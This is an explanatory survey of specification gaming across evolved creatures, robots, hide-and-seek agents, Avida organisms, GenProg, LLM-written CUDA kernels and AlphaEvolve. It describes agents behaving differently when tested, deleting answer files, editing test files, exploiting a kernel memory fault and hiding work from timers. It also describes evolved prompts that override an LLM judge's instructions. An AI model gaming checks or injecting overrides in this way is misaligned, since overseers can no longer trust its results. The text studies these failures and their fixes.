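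*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, reports more recent cases, including hide-and-seek players that surfed on boxes. In another case, researchers used reinforcement learning to train teams of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II. The rewards rose as hoped, but the researchers watched the battles and saw the agents moving their units out of the area where they could control them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought well enough to win. The researchers stopped this by changing what happened at the boundary.

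### Simulators that are themselves neural networks

Some simulators are neural networks that learn the physics of a game or a robot from recordings, so a search can exploit anything the network has learned wrongly. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting and could make a fireball disappear as it formed, neither of which happens in the real game.

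The agent could find such tricks more easily because it had access to the simulator's internal state, not just to what a player would see. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that a policy that exploits these tricks usually fails in the real game because it relies on situations far from those in the training data, where the simulator's predictions are wrong.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measured this problem for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The researchers rebuilt a learned simulator using 10,000 recorded moments of walking, none of which included a fall. The rebuilt simulators accurately predicted recordings they had not been trained on, but were useless for training policies. In simulators made from a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. With the same policies in a conventional physics simulation, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

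The policies had moved into situations that the recordings did not cover. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original developers' policy. Even when given the true sequence of events leading up to a fall, the simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. A simulator trained only on successful walking had no examples of falls to learn from. However, the comparison did not involve a real robot, and the physics simulation used as the standard may have its own errors.

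### What failed on real robots

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot and a matching model in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. In early experiments, reinforcement learning produced policies that earned high rewards by rapidly jittering the simulated robot's feet. The jittering moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one.

To fix this, Lupu and colleagues sent rapid commands to the simulated motors and adjusted the softness and damping of the robot's contact with the ground until it stopped sliding. They also gave the motors a delayed response with a time constant of 0.12 seconds. With the simplest kind of delay, a motor would carry out about 80% of a movement repeated once a second, but only about a quarter of one repeated five times a second, so jittering would achieve much less.

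After these changes, the researchers trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tried ten of them on the real robot. All ten made it walk in the right direction. But the policy that was fastest in simulation came sixth on the real robot, so simulation was still an unreliable way to choose the best one.

The reversal was more extreme in *No Eyes, No Problem* (2026), where a robot hand rotated two balls in its palm. The policy that performed best in simulation, at almost one rotation per second, performed worst on the real hand, which could not keep up with the policy's abrupt commands. Randomly varying how fast the simulated joints could respond led to smoother, slower movements that the real hand followed more closely, but the hand still dropped a ball in every trial.

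Another approach is to improve the simulator with measurements from the real machine. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, trained a four-legged robot with an arm to throw, lift and pull. They found that rewards such as throwing distance encouraged policies to exploit simulator errors. The arm was especially hard to simulate because its gears have complicated friction and respond with a lag.

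The researchers recorded how the real joints moved in response to several minutes of test commands, and trained a neural network to correct the forces in the simulator until the simulated joints moved the same way. With this correction, simulated and real throws matched more closely than with standard methods, and the real throws went further. The earlier mismatch shows that the simulator was inaccurate, but not how much of the simulated distance came from policies exploiting its errors and how much from errors that would have affected any throw.

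## Hide-and-seek players that surfed on boxes

Most of these simulated creatures and robots had a task that stayed the same. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek against each other in MuJoCo, so each team's task changed whenever its opponents learned something new. The hiders learned to build forts, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach. The researchers expected the sequence to end there, but about 270 million games later, the seekers were standing on boxes and riding them across the floor. The game's unrealistic treatment of movement made this possible.

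### The rules of the game

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game of hide-and-seek with one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena contained three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms whose layout changed between games. Each agent was a sphere that could push itself across the floor, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents could see other agents and objects only within a 135-degree cone in front of them, and only if nothing blocked the view.

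A game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. In each of the other 144 steps, every hider gained a point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. Each seeker received the opposite score. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. They got no points for using boxes or ramps.

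The agents learned by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. They all used the same neural network, which received each agent's role as one of its inputs, so their opponents became stronger as the network improved.

### Six stages in 458 million games

| Stage | Games played by then | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early in training | Hiders fled and seekers pursued them |
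| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders moved boxes together or against walls and locked them |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers dragged a ramp to the fort and jumped in |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders first locked the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers used a locked ramp to board a box, then rode it to the fort |
| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders locked all the boxes before building |

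These counts are approximate. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* and the others from Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues also report that their standard setup took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach ramp defence. At that speed, 458 million games would take just under five days. This agrees with Thor Benson's (2019) report in the online magazine Inverse that about 4,000 games ran in parallel for five days.

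The score was a poor measure of this progress. One team's gain was the other's loss, so a falling score could mean that a team had got worse or that its opponents had improved. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. The hiders' score kept falling even after they had learned to counter surfing, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than single hiders, and teams of three locked 36% more.

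Quanta Magazine reports that the first four stages did not surprise the researchers. Baker and colleagues write that they had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and OpenAI mentions strategies that "we did not know our environment supported" in its post about the project. The expectation was reasonable because the hiders seemed to have removed the seekers' only means of climbing. However, the seekers could still climb a locked ramp, though they could not move it.

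After ramp defence, no new strategy appeared for about 270 million games, more than twice as long as the first three stages lasted together. If training had stopped at 300 million games, the researchers would have reported four stages and no surfing.

### Why a seeker could ride a box

The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so a seeker dragged a box next to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp and moved onto the box. It then grabbed the box and pushed itself towards the fort, and the box moved with it.

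A real person standing on a box cannot travel like this. People walk by pushing backwards on whatever is under their feet. On a box, the forward push on the person and the backward push on the box are equal, so they cannot carry the two along together. In the game, moving meant applying a force directly to the agent, with no opposite push on the floor or the box. The force worked whether or not the agent was on the ground, and grabbing bound the agent to the box, so both accelerated. In simplified form,

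acceleration = (F − friction) / (mass of agent + mass of box)

where F is the agent's movement force and the friction is between the box and the floor. For a real person, F would be a force between two parts of the same moving system and would drop out of the equation.

The fault was in how the researchers had defined movement, although Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. The simulator, MuJoCo, calculated the effects of a force that should not have existed. The force was a convenient substitute for legs or wheels when an agent was on the floor, but it also let an agent on a box move without pushing on anything outside itself, as Sims's creatures had done with their paddles.

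### Other exploits found during development

OpenAI says in its post that agents often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists the post's examples, including one in which seekers discovered that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Hiders learned to remove ramps from the arena by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles, which exploited an error in how the simulator handled contact between objects. This was a more complete defence than locking the ramps, because seekers couldn't use a ramp outside the arena to climb onto a box.

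In early versions of the game, the playing area had no boundary. Some hiders picked up an object during the preparation phase and kept running away, using it to block the seekers' view. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders therefore always won, whereas Packt Hub describes the behaviour as rare. Baker and colleagues added outer walls and the penalty for leaving the area. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the penalty was a backup in case agents escaped through the walls. It probably also discouraged agents from leaving when there were no walls, since Baker and colleagues varied whether the outer walls were present.

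The hiders could run away because the designers had left out a boundary that a human player would have taken for granted. The hiders' head start made running away worthwhile. The strategy did not depend on an error in the physics.

### Hiders that trapped the seekers

Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which the score depended on food instead of visibility. Three hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers. The pellets were scattered over a large central square, in an arena with outer walls and seven long boxes. Whenever a seeker collected a pellet, each seeker gained 3 points and each hider lost 3. The seekers could not move for the first 100 of the 200 steps, and the hiders could not move for the last 60.

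During the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance and quickly placed a box without blocking its teammates' way out. They used two boxes to make the trap more secure. Baker and colleagues call the behaviour "completely surprising"; they had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

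The trap was easier to build than the fort because the corner already formed two of its sides. It was also physically realistic. The rules kept the seekers from moving themselves but still allowed other players to move them.

Penalties for going near the walls made the trap less rewarding, but the hiders still preferred it to building a fort around the food. In the main version, hiders lost points near the walls only after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, they learned the trap with half as much training, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long as in the main version, and the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers away.

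### How competition changes the problem

When one agent faces a fixed task, a designer can at least ask which behaviour would score highest. In a contest, the answer depends on the opponent. If h is the hiders' current policy, the best policy for the seekers is

s\* = the policy s that maximises R(s, h)

where R is the seekers' average score. Whenever the hiders learn something, h changes and s\* may change with it. The seekers' response then changes the hiders' problem in the same way. Baker and colleagues call the resulting series of tasks an autocurriculum, a term they take from Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind.

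The flaw that allowed surfing existed from the first game, but seekers had little use for it while they could drag a ramp straight to the fort. It became valuable once the hiders locked the ramps far away. A designer checking the movement rule at the fort-building stage could have noticed that agents could push themselves in mid-air and still judged this harmless. To predict surfing, the designer would have needed to foresee forts, ramp use and ramp defence, and then ask which flaws would matter in that situation.

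In competition, an agent can also raise its score by making another agent do worse. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from PAIRED, a 2020 method in which one network sets tasks for a learner and the learner's rival. The task-setter is rewarded for the gap between the rival's score and the learner's, which should encourage possible tasks that the learner has not yet mastered.

The method failed in a robotics experiment where the task-setter controlled forces on the robot's joints. The task-setter appeared to distinguish the learner from the rival and apply stronger forces to the learner. The score gap widened, but the tasks did not become fairer tests. The researchers never established how the task-setter told the two apart. The learner and the rival may have come to move through different situations, which made them distinguishable.

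*Evolving Deception* (2026) studies language-model agents that adapt by revising the text they work from, and treats their deceptive strategies as a related side effect of competitive pressure.

### How much depended on scale and design

Competition alone was not enough to produce the six stages. Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less varied games, keeping the amount of data per update the same:

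| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | Varied | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | Varied | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Varied | Varied | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Varied | Varied | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Varied | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

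In two of the settings that reached only two stages, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields instead of building proper forts. Baker and colleagues conclude that variety helps new strategies appear, but the table only partly supports this. In games with walls, fixing the team size, the number of boxes and their shapes did not change the number of stages. Removing the walls reduced variety, but it also removed surfaces that hiders could use to complete a fort, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

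A simpler version of the game suggests that the walls themselves mattered. Its inner walls never moved, and only the doors changed position. The agents still went through four stages. Hiders blocked the doors with boxes, seekers used a ramp to climb over the walls, and hiders then learned to pull the ramp into the room before blocking the doors.

The agents also needed enough computation to learn ramp defence. The standard setup used a batch of 64,000 short sequences of play for each update to the network. With batches of 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more games to learn it. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never learned it within the games allowed.

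The critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, also needed access to the full state of the game. When the researchers restricted it to what the agent could see, the agents did not progress beyond using ramps with the same amount of computation. Small rule changes, such as giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared with the team, could also greatly increase the number of games needed.

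In one variant, the hiders could earn extra points by eating food that kept reappearing at new places within an area in the middle of the arena. When this area was a fifth of the arena's width, they learned to build a fort around all of it. When it was a sixth, they learned to do this with a third as much training. When it was a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

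These results suggest that the sequence of six stages was much less inevitable than it appears when listed. Surfing remains just as hard to predict, because the researchers chose the settings without knowing that it was possible.

The agents' skills were also narrower than their play suggested. Baker and colleagues gave agents trained on hide-and-seek five new tasks, with further training on each. On three, these agents learned faster and did better than agents that started from scratch or had trained by seeking out unfamiliar situations. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that had never built anything. In Quanta Magazine's article, Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether the goal of such work is to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability humans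 and higher animals have to solve new problems.

### Repeating the game

In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) repeated the hide-and-seek experiment with their own training system. They report matching the quality of OpenAI's solutions up to five times faster than OpenAI's system, and they also solved a harder version using more than 15,000 processor cores. This shows that the result did not depend on OpenAI's training software. The replication is not fully independent, because Yi Wu worked on both studies.

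Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, used far less computation and let the agents fly, so they did not need ramps. Hiders protected themselves by blocking doors and windows. The researchers trained the hiders on four increasingly difficult levels and rewarded them for each opening they closed. Without the levels, hiders had learned only to run away after 3.3 million training steps.

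Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original. However, the original figure is for games of 240 steps each, which amount to 6 billion steps. Even the corrected comparison is weak evidence of efficiency, because the original hiders received no reward for closing a door and had to discover that it was useful.

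*AgentGarten* (2026) replaced the untrained network with a pretrained AI model that had general knowledge of objects and tools. One hider prepared the arena and then handed over to one seeker. Both saw the game only as images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its attempts and added lessons to written notes for the next round.

The hiders were building shelters by round 4 and the seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by round 10, after about 50 games, compared with 100 million for the 2019 agents. *AgentGarten* warns against directly comparing their efficiency, since the 2019 agents started with no knowledge. The figures also come from a single recorded run. Knowing what a ramp is for would help a model find the strategies that Baker's team had expected, but it might not help with one like surfing, which depends on a quirk of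 the simulator. The milestones in *AgentGarten* end with ramp use.

### Training against a history of opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to test more directly how changing opponents affect what a search finds. The experiments used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which two or more small programs, called warriors, share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. Instructions and data occupy the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code or its own.

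A language model wrote new warriors and modified existing ones, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the best of each behavioural type. In round t, the search looked for

wₜ = the warrior w with the highest average fitness against w₀, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁

Each new warrior therefore had to cope with the champions of all earlier rounds. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, both teams used the current network.

When the researchers ran only one round, against a single opponent, the search produced specialists. Together, the specialists from many such searches defeated or matched 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but any one of them defeated only about 28% because it had adapted too closely to the opponent it evolved against. With more rounds, the warriors became better against human-written opponents they had not faced during evolution. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for game strategies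 written by language models. The strategies overfit to a fixed evaluation, while an evaluation that changed along with them continued to favor generally robust ones.

The warriors from separate runs of *Digital Red Queen* also behaved more alike as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution in nature, such as the separate origins of eyes in insects and mammals. Where such convergence occurs, a designer could learn about the likely outcome of a contest by running it several times, even if they couldn't predict the individual steps. The number of rounds would still matter, because a shorter hide-and-seek experiment would have ended with the ramps locked away and the seekers apparently beaten.

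## Evolved programs that exploited the tests that scored them

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. He timed each new mutant in a separate test and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying during the test and to copy quickly outside it. Later searches exploited tests of sorting programs, code for graphics processors and mathematical constructions. Some of the researchers' fixes closed a single loophole, and others ruled out a whole class of exploits.

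### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Ofria was studying how digital organisms like the Avida programs cope with high mutation rates. Lehman and colleagues explain that the organisms could improve either by performing tasks, which let them run their code faster and so copy themselves sooner, or by becoming robust, so that mutations harmed them less. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he had to prevent any gain in copying speed.

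His system paused at every mutation and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that copied faster than their parents and kept the rest in the population. Copying rates stayed constant for a while, then unexpectedly began to rise.

The test environment gave every organism the same inputs. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, which requires only a program whose behaviour depends on its inputs. A mutant that did not copy itself in the test could not be faster than its parent, so the system kept it.

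Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment's inputs. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms had evolved to use their random inputs so that they only sometimes performed the tasks that made them faster.

Suppose a mutant performs a task half the time. It has a 50% chance of not performing the task during the test, and so of surviving. Its exact copies never take the test, because only a new mutation triggers one. If an ordinary organism becomes two in a given period and one that performs the task becomes four, the surviving mutant's line triples on average. After n periods, its expected number of descendants, relative to an ordinary organism's, is

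½ × (3/2)ⁿ

The factor of ½ reflects the risk of deletion, which the mutant faces only once, while the factor of 3/2 reflects the gain in copying, which recurs every period. The mutant is therefore behind after one period (0.75), but ahead after two (1.125) and by a factor of about 29 after ten. A mutant that always performed the task would gain more per period, but the test would delete it every time.

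Descendants that mutate again must retake the test, which reduces the advantage. But in this example, if half of all copies carried a new mutation and the test deleted half of those, the line would still gain on ordinary organisms, since 3/2 × 3/4 = 1.125.

Randomising the inputs had stopped organisms from recognising the test, but it did not solve the problem. Ofria finally solved it by tracking copying rates along each organism's line of descent and deleting, while the population was running, any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. This defeated every strategy that relied on behaving differently in a separate test, because it measured the copying that determined an organism's success.

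### Repaired programs that were still broken

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. The user supplies a buggy program and a set of tests, and GenProg evolves altered versions of the program. A version's fitness is the number of tests it passes.

When MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contains no numbers out of order.

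A test that also required the output to contain the same numbers as the input would have rejected the empty list and every other wrong answer, since a given set of numbers has only one sorted arrangement. The program could still have failed on lists outside the tests.

In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, so the scoring program had nothing to compare outputs against and gave every candidate full marks.

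The deletion helped all the candidates equally, so selection did not favour the one responsible. But a single candidate that happened to delete the files was enough to make the scores meaningless. Storing the files where candidates could not change them would have prevented any tampering with the answers.

Another project limited each candidate's processor time to stop programs from running indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. A limit on total elapsed time would have caught them.

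Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually stopped all these exploits by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour, and that GenProg then produced genuine repairs.

Evolved programs can exploit contests in a similar way. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output format allowed it to choose squares extremely far away. It won many games by immediately choosing such a square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

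### Kernels that did not do the work

GenProg mutated code blindly. In newer searches, as in the Core War experiments, a language model writes the altered versions. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. It writes kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's graphics processors.

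The system worked on KernelBench, a set of 250 operations written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. For each operation, it first produced a kernel that gave the same results as the PyTorch version. It then prompted language models with up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and requested better ones. Each round produced four new kernels, which the system checked for correctness and timed.

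The company reported that 186 of the 250 kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speedup of 1.52 among those 186 and speedups of more than 50 for a few operations. A Twitter user, @main_horse, then tested the kernels and found that the system had been cheating. The revised report acknowledges a memory exploit that avoided the correctness check in "a small percentage of cases". The company's public statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), refers to "a number of cases".

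*Kevin* (2025), which trained a language model to write kernels, describes a fault in KernelBench that probably explains the exploit. The test ran the PyTorch version first, then the new kernel. When the new kernel requested memory for its output, it could receive the block that still held PyTorch's correct answer. A kernel that calculated only 10 of 1,000 numbers and left the rest of the block unchanged would then pass the check.

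*Kevin* solved this by running the new kernel first, before the correct answer was in memory. The change did not protect other parts of the test, such as the timer.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) later retested the kernels Sakana released. On the simplest of KernelBench's three levels, Sakana had reported a median speedup of 1.13 over PyTorch and 63 successful tasks. The retest found a median of 0.82 and only 22 successful tasks, so a typical kernel was slower than PyTorch. Sakana had not published its original scripts, so part of the drop may come from differences in measurement.

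*EvoEngineer* also repeated the search with the exploit removed and obtained a median speedup of 1.10. The method could therefore find real improvements, but the released kernels were a poor guide to their size.

### Correct kernels for badly designed tasks

In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an improved version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded the nearly 90 tasks they considered faulty.

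Unlike the memory exploit, their two examples of exploitative kernels both give the right answer. One multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch version treated both as full matrices, which takes about N³ multiplications when they are N by N. The kernel only scaled each row of the ordinary matrix, which gives the same result with N² multiplications, and it was 51 times faster. Any competent programmer could have achieved much of that speedup by rewriting the PyTorch version.

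The other task combined a three-dimensional convolution, an operation common in image processing, with several further steps. One step averaged the results down to a single number at each position, and the next applied the softmax function, the formula that turned lever preferences into probabilities in the two-lever example. For a single number x, it gives

exp(x) / exp(x) = 1

The result was always 1, whatever the convolution produced, so the kernel wrote 1 directly and was 124 times faster. It was correct for this task but useless as a faster convolution. Sakana's first report had presented diagonal matrices and combined three-dimensional convolutions as examples of speedups of more than 50 times.

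To find such tasks, Lange and colleagues looked for general signs of weakness. They excluded tasks whose outputs barely changed when the inputs did, and tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because a wrong answer could then fall within the permitted error. They also used a language model to identify inefficient PyTorch versions. These criteria can be applied without knowing in advance how a kernel might exploit the task.

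Their replacement benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, so a kernel that works for only one configuration fails. During the search, however, it timed kernels on only one configuration. Some of the resulting kernels, including one for layer normalisation, a common operation, lost much of their advantage on input sizes not used in the search.

### Exploits of the timer

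Kernel searches can also produce a false speedup by running work that the timer does not measure. A graphics processor can handle several queues of work, called streams. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system trained by reinforcement learning created extra streams, which distorted KernelBench's timing. The measured speedup was 18-fold, but the computation was no faster.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) sorts the exploits it observed into three families:

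- Concurrency exploits hide work from the timer, for example on a separate stream.
- State caching takes advantage of the timing loop's repetition, for example by reusing a result from an earlier run.
- Environment manipulation interferes with the program that runs the test.

Some kernels returned a placeholder instead of a result and did the calculation only when the test checked the answer, after the timing had ended. The benchmark now requires a kernel's output to be complete, which blocks such delays regardless of how they are implemented. It also counts active threads (the separate strands of a running program) and checks whether the memory addresses of important functions have changed. The address check can detect many ways of replacing a function, but it covers only the functions that the designers thought to include.

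Researchers can also look for exploitation after the fact. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares the score an agent can see with its performance on tasks hidden from it. The study covers three leading language models in five configurations and thousands of attempts to improve kernels and other algorithms. If the visible score rises while performance on the hidden tasks stays the same or falls, the agent has raised its score without improving the program.

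*EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on programming tasks that made cheating easy. Agents could write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files, much as a GenProg candidate had deleted its target files. Adding hidden tests barely improved detection, but a language model that judged the code was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous.

### Mathematical scores that were only approximate

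AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, also combines evolution with language models. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. In most cases they evolved programs that searched for a construction, such as an arrangement of spheres, within a fixed time, and scored each program by the best construction it found. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

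The first problem they attempted asks for a function f that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

minimum over t from 0 to 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Mathematicians had proved that no function could score more than 0.411. At this stage the researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. The system always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited errors in these estimates to score above the proven limit.

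Such an error can be large. Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by sampling its height at every hundredth. If a function equals 1 within 0.0001 of each sampled point and 0 elsewhere, the program will estimate its area as 1, when the true area is 0.02.

Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are flat except for jumps at regular intervals. This would remove the whole class of integration errors. If the steps have width h and heights a₁, a₂ and so on, the integral for a shift of k steps is exactly

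h · Σᵢ aᵢ aᵢ₊ₖ

The integral changes linearly between whole steps, so its minimum must lie at a whole number of steps if the steps divide the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. A computer can therefore check every relevant shift with only tiny rounding errors. The researchers did not return to this problem, but step functions helped them improve the known bounds on several related ones.

Other checks were unreliable because they tested a condition at a limited number of points. For example, many problems require a function to be positive everywhere. The function (x − 0.503)(x − 0.507) is negative between 0.503 and 0.507, but a check at every hundredth would find only positive values. A finer grid would catch this function but miss one with a narrower dip.

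Rounding errors can also affect the score. In one problem about where a function last changes sign, the researchers compared a fast check that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions, which eliminate rounding errors in the arithmetic.

An approximate score can be safe to use if a theorem shows that the remaining error doesn't affect the result. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve was scored on the total overlap between spheres. When the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could prove that an arrangement with no overlaps existed nearby. With this method, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

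*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study using AlphaEvolve, describes designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" as one of the mathematician's tasks.

### Language models as unreliable judges

Georgiev and colleagues also tried problems whose tests included language models. In one, an evolved program had to identify a hidden function by evaluating it at chosen points and questioning a model that had the answer. Scoring one program took hundreds of questions, so the researchers used a very cheap model. They told it never to reveal the function completely.

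The early evolved programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs used wordings that sometimes made the model mention the formula in its reply. The best programs then got the model to reveal the function as quickly as possible.

The researchers restricted the model to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes", so it could no longer quote the formula, however a program worded its question. This prevented a class of leaks, but the test was still unreliable because the cheap model often gave the wrong answer.

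A logic puzzle had the same weakness. Three guards stood in front of doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only when the question was about the prize behind door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Choosing a door at random would win $70 on average.

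AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time. It asked a guard what he would say if asked about the prize. A liar has to lie about his own lie, so he gives the true answer. But cheap language models played the guards and often got such convoluted questions wrong, so the strategy won only $83 on average. The search went on to find questions that the models would answer better.

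| What the question did | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Asked what the guard would say if asked about the prize | $83 to $94, depending on the wording |
| Presented itself as an objective check of a fact | $96 |
| Asked the guard to answer as the one who always told the truth | $98 |
| Announced a system error and told the guard to answer truthfully | $103 |
| Announced an override of all the guard's instructions | $110 |

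The final question broke the rules of the puzzle but earned a perfect score. The correct strategy should have earned that score too, but the test penalised it because the guards did not follow their own rules. The faulty test therefore made the exploit both possible and necessary for a perfect score.

Unlike Ofria's experiment, this search produced a written explanation of its strategy. The output of the language model that wrote the mutations included a proposal for a "prompt injection" (an instruction designed to override a model's existing ones) and the statement "we attack the framework of the simulation itself".

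## Could the designers have foreseen these strategies?

Researchers have given four reasons why such strategies are hard to foresee. Nobody can predict what some programs will do without running them. Engineers design with simplified models, which a search can ignore. Physical devices can respond to influences that nobody listed, and a score rarely matches exactly what the designer wants. Each reason partly explains the difficulty, but none proves that a particular strategy was unforeseeable, and designers did predict some of the behaviour in these cases.

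### Programs that nobody can predict without running

Lehman and colleagues base their explanation of surprise on a result in theoretical computer science. The argument has three steps:

1. For many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them.
2. An evolutionary experiment on a computer is a program.
3. The experimenter therefore could not have known the outcome in advance.

No predictor can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program will ever switch on a light. The argument goes back to a proof that Alan Turing published in 1936. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor would be wrong about that program. A similar proof shows that, for programs with a time limit, no predictor can be always right and always much faster than running the program.

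These proofs rule out only a predictor that never fails, and they rely on a program written to defeat it. People can still predict a great deal about ordinary programs. A few lines of algebra show that a taller tower travels further when it topples, or that the Euler method adds energy to a fast oscillation. Anyone could have done both calculations before Karl Sims evolved his first creature.

To prevent an exploit, a designer needs to predict only the kind of behaviour that the score will favour, not the exact genome or network that a search will produce. Extrapolating from the early part of a run can help predict how well a model will perform, but not what methods it will use. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the most important part of the change in a model's weights grew roughly in a straight line during training, across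 eight language models and seven training algorithms. Extrapolating from a short early period made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. In the hide-and-seek experiment, however, box surfing appeared after about 270 million games without a new strategy, and extrapolating from those games would probably have missed it.

The argument is weaker still for evolved hardware. The tone discriminator's behaviour depended on the silicon as well as the program that evolved it, so predicting it would have required facts about the chip. Lehman and colleagues say they have no formal proof that digital evolution produces surprises, and they rely on their anecdotes instead.

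### What engineers leave out

Thompson gave a more practical explanation. To design a circuit like his on paper, an engineer would need equations for how every piece of metal, oxide and silicon affects the others, and would have to consider them all at every stage. This is not feasible, so engineers divide a circuit into parts they can understand separately, restrict how those parts can affect each other, and combine them into larger ones. An evolutionary algorithm does not need these simplifications because it changes the real circuit and measures the result, so it can find designs that the engineer's method excludes.

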